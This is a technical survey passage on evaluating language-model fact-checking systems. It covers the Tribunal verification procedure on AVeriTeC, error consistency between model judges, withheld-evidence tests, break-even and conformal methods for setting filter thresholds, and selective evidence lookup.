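The November 2026 frozen-packet study of the Tribunal used 300 claims from AVeriTeC. The reference verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45, so always giving the same answer would score at most 35%. Each packet mixed the annotators' questions and answers for the claim with similar-looking items written for other claims. Most packets had eight items.

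A Tribunal hearing has five steps:

1. Two model calls, the Advocate and the Challenger, read the claim and the packet without seeing each other's replies. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim. The Advocate looks for the strongest case in either direction, and the Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
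2. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited passage and discards any that doesn't.
3. A third call, the Auditor, reads the claim, the packet and the remaining quotations. It decides whether each finding's quotations show the claim to be true, show it to be false, or do neither. Its prompt conceals who proposed the finding and whether they thought it supported or refuted the claim.
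4. The program accepts a finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposed one and the finding passes some further rules, such as a rule that compared figures must cover the same period.
5. The program sets the verdict. If all the accepted findings support the claim, the verdict is "supported", and if all refute it, the verdict is "refuted". Findings on both sides give "conflicting evidence". If the program has accepted no findings, the Tribunal abstains.

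A final model call writes an explanation but can't change the verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposed reading because earlier research had found that a model shifts towards a judgement it has been shown, even when told to ignore it. The quotation check can detect invented quotations but doesn't assess whether real ones are relevant.

A Tribunal can work alone or as a second stage after a judge. In the second arrangement, which the study calls replacement, the Tribunal's verdict replaces the judge's unless the Tribunal abstains.

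### What the extra computation bought

The next table compares the main options. A decision is any verdict other than "not enough information". Tokens and seconds are averages per claim on the researchers' own machine.

| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Decisions | Decisions that were right | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| Judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
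| Judge, Gemma 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 | 59 |
| Judge, Nemotron 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 | 18 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone, Qwen 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
| Qwen 9B judge with Tribunal replacement | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote raised the 9B judge's total of correct verdicts by ten and the replacement procedure raised it by nine, each using about five times the tokens. There were 15 claims that only the vote got right and 14 that only the replacement procedure did. Unlike the vote, replacement leaves a record of quoted findings. That record would be useful to a user who checks verdicts, but the study measured only whether the labels were right. In the earlier test with retrieved evidence, the researchers read the three repairs that replacement made and found that two rested on faulty reasoning.

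The Tribunal alone did worse than the judge because it often abstained. On the 166 claims the Tribunal decided, it was right on 130 and the judge was right on 121. On the 132 claims where it abstained, abstaining was correct for 34, while the judge was right on 63. Two failed hearings account for the rest of the gap.

The Tribunal was also at a disadvantage on the 45 claims labelled "conflicting evidence". It can return that verdict only if the Auditor accepts findings on both sides, which happened in two of 958 decisions across all its versions. The Tribunal got none of the 45 right, but the 9B judge got only seven.

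The program's own rules caused some abstentions. One claim said that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three answers in the packet put the share at about 8% to 11%. The two Qwen judges and the Gemma judge all answered "refuted". In one version of the Tribunal, both proposers quoted these figures and the Auditor agreed that they refuted the claim, but the program rejected the finding because the claim didn't state the period of the comparison, as a rule required. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on this claim. Rules like this blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings, even though the Auditor had agreed with those findings.

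### Why the larger judge scored lower

The 27B judge was right on 30 fewer claims than the 9B judge from the same family, a difference of ten points (interval 4.7 to 15.3). It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge, but was right slightly more often when it did decide.

One claim said that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but gave no names. The 9B judge matched the claim to this attack and answered "supported", the reference verdict. The 27B and Gemma judges abstained because nothing linked the named men to the attack. Abstaining is defensible, especially since the prompt required evidence for the whole claim.

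The scores therefore reflect both how strictly and how well a judge reads. The 27B judge was right on only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the 9B judge, but it was right on 38 of the 45 claims labelled "not enough information", compared with 33. The two were almost equal on refuted claims. At the same success rates, the 9B judge's lead would fall from ten points to about six with the mix of claims in the earlier AVeriTeC audit, where most claims were refuted.

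The test conditions may also have favoured the smaller model. The researchers had developed the prompt with it, and they didn't try one written for the 27B model. All the models were compressed versions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The result shows that a builder can't assume a larger model will score higher with an existing prompt, but not that small models judge better in general.

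### The Auditor matters more than the proposers

Pavlíček and colleagues tested six ways of assigning models to the Tribunal's roles. In the table, the judge is the Qwen model that served as the Advocate, either 9B or 27B. "Overturned" counts the judge's correct verdicts that the Tribunal replaced with wrong ones.

| Proposers | Auditor | Tribunal alone | Judge alone | Judge with replacement | Overturned |
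|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 164 | 186 | 195 | 7 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 153 | 186 | 197 | 7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 156 | 156 | 176 | 8 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 161 | 156 | 186 | 7 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 164 | 156 | 177 | 6 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 161 | 156 | 176 | 8 |

Replacement improved both judges, but it also overturned between 3.8% and 5.1% of their correct verdicts, above the 2% limit the researchers had set before the study. In their earlier test with retrieved evidence, the Tribunal had overturned no correct verdicts. The judge in that test had fewer to lose, because it was right on only 50 of the 100 claims in the first set and 39 of the 100 in the second. Its errors also overlapped closely with the Tribunal's. On the second set, the judge had also been wrong on all 22 claims that the Tribunal got wrong.

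The six versions made similar numbers of correct decisions, but the Auditor largely determined which claims they decided. Two versions with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims. Two versions with the same proposers but different Auditors, one 9B and one 27B, did so on only 72% to 75%. With findings from the same 9B proposers, the program accepted 106 supporting findings when the Auditor was 9B and only 68 when it was 27B. The 27B model was thus as cautious in this role as it was as a judge. Even Nemotron, by far the weakest judge, did no visible harm as the Challenger. Builders who can choose only one model carefully should make it the Auditor and test candidates as judges on similar claims.

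### Models from different families can make the same errors

Builders often mix models from different companies in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. To test this, Pavlíček and colleagues measured error consistency, which allows for the fact that two accurate judges will often agree:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of claims on which both judges are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is what two independent judges with the same accuracies would have. Two judges that are each right 60% of the time would overlap on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of claims by chance. If they overlap on 76%, κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

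The 27B Qwen judge agreed more closely with the Gemma judge (κ = 0.78) than with the 9B Qwen judge (κ = 0.52). Gemma and the 27B Qwen model both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them, probably because both abstained too often. Using Gemma to audit the 27B model's findings didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the 27B judge's.

Replacement produced the largest gain, ten points, when the 9B model audited findings from the 27B model. That version also had the lowest error consistency with its judge, at 0.34. But that judge had more errors to correct, and the combination was right on 186 claims, the same number as the 9B judge alone, while taking about 259 seconds per claim instead of 46.

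### Withholding the annotated evidence

The study also tested packets containing none of the annotated evidence, as if a filter had deleted it all. The researchers filled these packets with items written for other claims. Since these items weren't supposed to settle the claim being checked, the expected response was to abstain.

| Procedure | Decisions with annotated evidence | Decisions without it | Of those, matching the reference verdict |
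|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 203 | 43 | 27 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 146 | 21 | 17 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 166 | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B proposers and 27B Auditor | 149 | 25 | 19 |

The four procedures still decided 7% to 14% of the 300 claims. The 27B model made fewer unsupported decisions than the 9B model, but it also abstained more often when the evidence was present.

It's hard to say how many of these decisions were errors. Between 63% and 81% matched the reference verdict, whereas random guesses between "supported" and "refuted" would have matched about 35%. The judge may have relied on memorized answers, although it was instructed not to use outside knowledge. An accuracy score would count such a verdict as correct even though no valid evidence supports it.

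Memory could affect stronger models even more, given how well Claude Opus 4.8 did on AVeriTeC claims without evidence. A claim's wording can also give clues to its label. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, a simple classifier trained on the words of AVeriTeC claims scored 37.1 on macro-F1 without any evidence, compared with 23.3 for random labels.

Some of the substitute items may also have been relevant, because the researchers had chosen ones with similar wording. Others only looked relevant. For example, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a substitute item said that an unrelated news story came from a prank website called React 365. Both proposers in the all-9B Tribunal quoted this item as refuting the claim, the Auditor agreed, and the Tribunal answered "refuted". The program's check could not catch the mistake because the quotation was genuine.

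A builder can separate these cases by asking the judge for a verdict on the claim alone and reading the passages cited for each decision. If the verdict is the same without the evidence packet and the cited passages don't justify it, it probably came from the model's memory or the claim's wording. Testing with claims about events after the model's training would reduce the influence of memory.

### The strongest models of late 2026

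No published study appears to have used a Tribunal, these validation rules or this withheld-evidence test with the strongest models of late 2026. The figures above come from open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues also used older or smaller models in their tests of deleted evidence. A builder can reuse the methods with a stronger judge, but the numbers will probably differ.

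The closest comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a model that returns a label and a probability without writing any text. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave both models the same 495 claims and source documents. Only Jev was right on 41 claims, and only Astra was right on 34. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.49). Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev.

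Jev and Astra tied in accuracy but made quite different errors. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. Astra would still be the better choice in a system meant to stop false statements. On the main score, which averages balanced accuracy over 11 datasets, Astra led by 0.56 points, less than the 0.8-point difference between two runs of Jev.

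The two researchers, who work for the AI company CustomGPT.ai, also simulated a system that passed claims to Astra only when Jev's answer was uncertain. The system matched Astra's score for about a third of the cost, but passing on the same share of claims at random did just as well. Astra did almost no step-by-step reasoning in the main test. With a higher reasoning setting, only six of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, although the prompt still discouraged written reasoning.

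A panel of models has shown a similar trade-off. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) combined two cheap models with a leading general-purpose model that they don't name. The panel counts evidence against a claim only if two members agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its balanced accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 79.6% for the leading model alone, a difference well within chance. The panel accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, which built the panel.

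Both studies used only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". A contradicted claim and a claim with too little evidence therefore get the same label, so the results can't show how often these models abstain when they should decide.

Adding stronger models to a group can raise its score. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims. Its score on development data rose from 93.5 to 96.2 after the team added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 and fixed a bug. Those were the two best single models in the test, so the gain may come more from their individual ability than from combining models.

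## Deciding how strict a filter should be

A stricter filter removes more of the text that distracts the judge, but also more of the evidence the judge needs. Three accuracy figures are enough to calculate how much lost evidence is too much.

### The break-even condition

Take only the claims for which the search found a complete evidence set. Let *n* be the judge's accuracy on these claims when it reads the whole pool without a filter. Let *c* be its accuracy when the filter has removed other text but left a complete set, and *m* its accuracy when the filter has left no complete set. If the filter breaks the evidence for a share *b* of the claims, accuracy with the filter is (1 − *b*)*c* + *bm*. This is higher than *n* when:

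*b* < (*c* − *n*) / (*c* − *m*)

Suppose *n* is 0.75, *c* is 0.80 and *m* is 0.40. The limit is then 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. If the filter loses passages independently, it must keep 87.5% of them when each claim needs one passage, 95.7% when each needs three and 97.4% when each needs five.

The limit depends heavily on the judge.

| Judge | *n* | *c* | *m* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
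| Hardly distracted by other text | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| Often right from memory | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Always abstains without complete evidence | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 6.3% |

A judge trained with REAL, which teaches a model to abstain when its evidence is missing, would be close to the last row.

The results of Bernardelle and colleagues for Llama-3.1-70B on FEVEROUS give a rough real example. The model scored 82% with the evidence alone, 62% with only the claim, and 70% with the evidence surrounded by irrelevant text of the least favourable length. If a broken set were no worse than having no evidence, a filter that removed all the irrelevant text could break up to 60% of the sets (0.12/0.20) without scoring lower than no filter. At the most favourable length the model scored 83%, so removing the irrelevant text would not have helped.

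A builder should measure *c* and *m* again at each level of strictness. Claims that need several passages usually lose their evidence first, and they may be harder for the judge to assess even with all the evidence.

### Claims with no useful evidence

Filtering can also help when the pool contains nothing that settles the claim, because it removes related text that might tempt the judge into a false verdict. Let *s* be the share of claims with a complete set in the pool, and suppose that the right verdict for all the others is "not enough information". If the judge correctly abstains on a share *u* of those others without the filter and *v* with it, the filter helps when:

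*b* < (*c* − *n*) / (*c* − *m*) + [(1 − *s*) / *s*] × (*v* − *u*) / (*c* − *m*)

If 30% of claims in the example have no useful evidence and the filter raises correct abstentions on them from 50% to 60%, the limit rises from 12.5% to 23.2%. If only 10% of claims have no useful evidence, the limit rises to 15.3%. A threshold chosen on a dataset with many such claims may therefore be too strict for a service that receives few.

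A filter could help some judges a lot. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched from a small store to all of Wikipedia, their judge lost most of its correct abstentions on FEVER. A filter might recover some of these, though they didn't test one for this purpose. If some claims are mislabelled "not enough information", the gain would look larger than it is.

### When errors have different costs

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. To give errors different weights, a builder can replace the three accuracies with average costs per claim, *K*ₙ, *K*꜀ and *K*ₘ. The filter then helps when:

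*b* < (*K*ₙ − *K*꜀) / (*K*ₘ − *K*꜀)

Suppose the errors in the example break down as follows.

| Evidence | False verdicts per 100 claims | Needless abstentions per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, unfiltered | 15 | 10 |
| Complete, filtered | 10 | 10 |
| Broken by the filter | 20 | 40 |

With equal penalties for false verdicts and needless abstentions, the limit is still 12.5%. If the penalty for a false verdict is five times that for a needless abstention, the three total penalties per 100 claims are 85, 60 and 140, and the limit rises to 25/80, or 31%. If the penalty for an abstention is four times that for a false verdict, the limit falls to 3.8%.

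The same method applies to validation rules. In the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues, the rules cancelled 24 verdicts, of which 14 were wrong, but abstaining was correct for only five of the 24 claims. The rules therefore removed 14 wrong verdicts and added 19 needless abstentions. That is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more than 19/14, or about 1.4, times as much harm as a needless abstention.

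False "supported" and "refuted" verdicts may also have different consequences. For example, wrongly supporting a claim about a cure could harm a patient, and wrongly refuting a politician's statement could amount to a false accusation.

### Setting the threshold step by step

1. Divide the labelled claims into a tuning set and a test set, and keep variants of the same claim together. Both sets should resemble the claims that users will submit.
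2. Run the search once and save the filter's score for every passage, so that each cut-off applies to the same pools.
3. Run the judge at several cut-offs, including one that removes nothing. Repeat one of these runs to see how many verdicts flip without any change.
4. Plot the retention rate and the share of complete sets against accuracy, with a separate line for each reference verdict.
5. Multiply each type of error by its cost and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. If two are nearly equal, choose the looser one, which leaves users more evidence to check.
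6. Compare the chosen cut-off with no filter on the unused test claims, using a paired test.

The next table shows invented results for 1,000 claims, of which 400 are supported, 300 are refuted and 300 have too little evidence.

| | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sets kept | 100% | 95% | 78% |
| Accuracy on supported claims | 80% | 79% | 66% |
| Accuracy on refuted claims | 80% | 79% | 70% |
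| Accuracy on "not enough information" | 60% | 72% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 74.0% | 76.9% | 72.9% |
| False "supported" verdicts | 105 | 70 | 38 |
| False "refuted" verdicts | 60 | 41 | 21 |
| Needless abstentions | 95 | 120 | 212 |

If false "supported" verdicts, false "refuted" verdicts and abstentions all have equal weight, the moderate filter is best. A website that publishes verdicts automatically might give them weights of 5, 3 and 1. The weighted totals are then 800 with no filter, 593 with the moderate filter and 465 with the strict filter, so the strict filter is best. An editor who reads the evidence behind every verdict may catch false ones quickly but have to research each abstention from scratch. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the totals are 545, 591 and 907, so the editor does best without a filter.

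The test on unused claims is necessary because the best score among several cut-offs is usually partly due to chance. A builder who adjusts the cut-off after seeing the test results needs to test it again on new claims.

### Conformal filtering

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, can limit how often a filter breaks a complete set. The builder chooses the highest acceptable rate, α, and collects *N* labelled claims whose pools contain a complete set. The calibration has three steps:

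1. For each claim, find the highest cut-off that would leave a complete set. For a single set, this is the score of its lowest-scoring passage. If the claim has several sets, use the one that gives the highest value.
2. Sort the *N* values from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate α(*N* + 1), round it down to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*th value as the cut-off. The filter keeps every passage that scores at least this much.

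Suppose the three Acme passages score 0.82, 0.58 and 0.22. The claim's value is 0.22, because any higher cut-off would remove the passage that places Alder in France. If the pool also included the obituary that calls Mira "French-born", scoring 0.74, the value would be 0.74.

With 199 calibration claims and α = 5%, *k* is 10. If the tenth-lowest value is 0.31, the filter keeps every passage that scores 0.31 or more. When the next claim's value is ranked with the 199 calibration values, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions. The filter breaks the claim's evidence only if that value is among the ten lowest, so the probability of a break is at most 10/200, or 5%. In the break-even example, accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 78%, three points higher than without the filter. With fewer than 19 calibration claims, *k* would be zero and the filter could not safely remove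 anything.

This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration claims and the new claim is equally likely. The condition holds when all the claims are drawn at random from one stream. It fails if the builder calibrates on Wikipedia claims and then checks political rumours, or if the search engine changes after calibration. The builder must also settle on the filter's scoring method before calibration, without training it on the calibration claims.

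The guarantee is an average, so results can be poor for some claims even when it holds. If three quarters of claims need one passage and keep their evidence 99% of the time, the overall rate would be 95% even if the rest kept theirs only 83% of the time. Separate thresholds for different topics or types of claim can help, but each group needs enough calibration claims of its own. The true rate of broken sets also depends on which calibration claims happen to be chosen. With 199 of them, it will usually be between about 2% and 8%.

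The guarantee covers only evidence that the search found. It doesn't ensure that the judge reads that evidence correctly or that the filter removes much. If the filter gives low scores to necessary passages, calibration will produce a low cut-off that leaves most of the irrelevant text in place. If alternative evidence is unmarked, the cut-off will be looser than necessary, and it can be too strict if the reference evidence doesn't settle the claim.

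### Keeping doubtful passages or making them recoverable

A filter can also be designed to lose less evidence. Researchers have tested the next three designs on question answering or counting, but not on fact-checking.

A filter can be prompted to keep a passage when in doubt. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) used such a prompt in a system that searches repeatedly for missing facts. For a question about the photographer Terry Richardson's age, the filter should keep a page about him that gives no birth date but remove one about Tony Richardson. The filter's F1 score ranged from 55.5% to 76.1% on four datasets, and the filter still removed some useful text. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, filtering was the main cause of only 1.5%, while the search was the main cause of 32.5%. The study didn't compare the prompt with a stricter one, so the prompt's wording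 may not explain why filtering caused so few of the errors.

Even this prompt could lead the filter to remove part of the Acme evidence, because it allows the filter to remove a passage that has no information about anything named in the question. "Mira was born in Alder" mentions neither Acme nor France, so the filter could delete it unless it linked that passage to the one about Acme's founder.

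Another option is to always keep the passages that the search ranks highest. In *NeocorRAG*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) always kept the top two of five passages. They kept each of the other three only if it contained a fact from a chain that a model had traced through the retrieved text. Averaged over four datasets, this halved the number of irrelevant passages from 2.8 to 1.4 per question, while the share of relevant passages that reached the model fell from 84.5% to 80.6%. The loss was largest on simple questions, where the share fell from 77.9% to 68.6%. Peng, Li and colleagues didn't test the filter without the rule that keeps the top two. That rule wouldn't keep the Alder passage if it ranked low, but a chain of facts from Acme to France might.

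A system can also store what it removes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, built one that answers questions such as how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. It saves the remaining passages after each round of filtering, so it can return to an earlier set if it has removed too much. With GPT-4o-mini, it kept 21.1% of the evidence, compared with 9.2% for the best alternative, but its counts were off by 3.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for an ordinary search. On a smaller collection, it kept 62.3% of the evidence and had the smallest average error. These results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the benefit of recovering discarded text.

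A fact-checking system could restore the removed passages whenever the judge abstains and then ask it again. In the earlier break-even example, the judge abstained on 40 of every 100 claims whose evidence the filter had broken. If restoring the passages corrected half of those abstentions, *m* would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and the break-even limit would double to 25%. But the restored text could also lead the judge to give false verdicts on claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so a builder should test both effects.

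### Ranking evidence so that readers can stop early

A system that shows evidence to people can rank the passages and let each reader decide when to stop. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, tested this on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. They scored each ranking by how many extra sentences someone would have to read before reaching a complete set:

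score = 1 / (1 + extra sentences)

A ranking scores 1 if it is perfect and 0.5 if the reader has to read one unnecessary sentence. The table shows average scores by the number of sentences needed.

| Ranking method | One sentence | Two sentences | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity to the claim | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, ranking all sentences at once | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
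| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The entailment model did worst when the evidence was spread over several sentences, as in the Acme example. Choosing one sentence at a time helped GPT-4o because it could look for evidence missing from the sentences it had already chosen.

Alt and colleagues then had five people check 100 claims, using either GPT-4o's ranking of the evidence or a fixed selection made by a model. With the ranking, they reached the right verdict 94% of the time and were undecided 5% of the time, compared with 74% and 23% with the fixed selection. They also read less with the ranking, an average of 2.5 sentences instead of 3.9. The fixed selections had often left out necessary evidence, and readers could not recover it.

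The study had only five participants, all with a background in computer science. It used no FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" and didn't test claims with conflicting evidence. When evidence conflicts, a reader who stops early might never see the passage that contradicts the first few.

### Looking up evidence for only some claims

If looking up evidence is expensive, a system can do it only for claims whose risk of error is high enough. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this approach on fact-checking with a panel of three small models. The panel first votes on each claim from memory, and the system rejects any claim that the majority rejects. If the majority accepts a claim, the system may have the same panel vote again with a trusted reference text.

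Whether it does so depends on an earlier test with labelled false claims. The system turns on the second vote if three conditions hold:

- The models' mistakes have an average correlation above 0.15.
- All three models accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.
- The excess is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05).

Looking up evidence only when the models disagree would miss their shared errors. For example, all three models accepted a claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013, but the correct date was July 12.

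Zhou and Lin created false claims by changing numbers or names in true FEVER claims. In the table, the false-accept rate is the share of false claims that the system accepts, and the true-accept rate is the share of true claims that it accepts.

| Procedure | Numbers: false accepts | Numbers: true accepts | Names: false accepts | Names: true accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
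| Evidence when models disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| JuryProbe | 0.0% | 58.1% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Evidence for every claim | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

JuryProbe looked up evidence for 50% of the claims in the numbers test and 38% in the names test. It accepted no false claims, but it rejected about four in ten true claims because it never rechecked a rejection. The references were also ideal, since each false claim differed from its reference by a single detail.

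On SciFact, Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted references with three sentences from a simple word-matching search. False accepts fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but true accepts also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%. The prompt didn't let the panel abstain, so the panel had to accept or reject each claim even when the retrieved sentences didn't settle it.

Looking up evidence can also increase false accepts. In another test, Zhou and Lin made false claims by adding a contradiction to true ones, such as an impossible order of years. The panel accepted only 1.3% of these claims from memory, but 13.8% when it read a reference for every claim. Many of the claims looked consistent with the references because the references didn't mention the contradictions. JuryProbe correctly left the second vote off in all ten of these trials.

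With equal numbers of true and false claims, using JuryProbe instead of checking every altered-number claim saves 0.50 lookups per claim but accepts 0.21 fewer true claims per claim processed. It is therefore better than checking everything only if a lookup costs more than 0.42 (0.21/0.50) times the value of accepting a true claim. For JuryProbe to also beat voting from memory, a lookup must cost less than 0.42 times the harm of accepting a false claim. For altered names, these lower and upper limits are 0.29 and 0.16, respectively.

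JuryProbe offers no guarantee like that of conformal filtering, and its calibration can go out of date. Zhou and Lin calibrated the system on the self-contradictory claims, a calibration that left the second vote off. When they then replaced those claims with altered-number claims, false accepts rose from 1.3% to 42.9%. When only a tenth of the false claims were of the new kind, a fresh test with 95 labelled false claims detected the risk in nine of ten trials, but one with 25 did so in only two. A builder should therefore recalibrate regularly, with enough claims to detect a small change.

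Evidence checks can also depend on how certain the system is about each part of a claim. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into short facts and uses a small model to estimate the probability that a given document supports each one. The system labels a fact as supported at 0.80 or above and refuted at 0.25 or below, with cut-offs taken from a separate calibration study. It searches trusted websites only for facts in between, and abstains if the web evidence conflicts with the document. On 300 biomedical claims, the system's F1 score was 66.7% with these searches and 62.0% without them.

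Vinod didn't compare this design with searching for every fact, so the results don't show how many errors the selective approach misses. A low probability of support can also mean the document doesn't mention the fact. In that case, the system would label the fact as refuted without searching, as a strict rule would. A builder could avoid this by searching for low-scoring facts too, or by labelling a fact as refuted only when a passage contradicts it.
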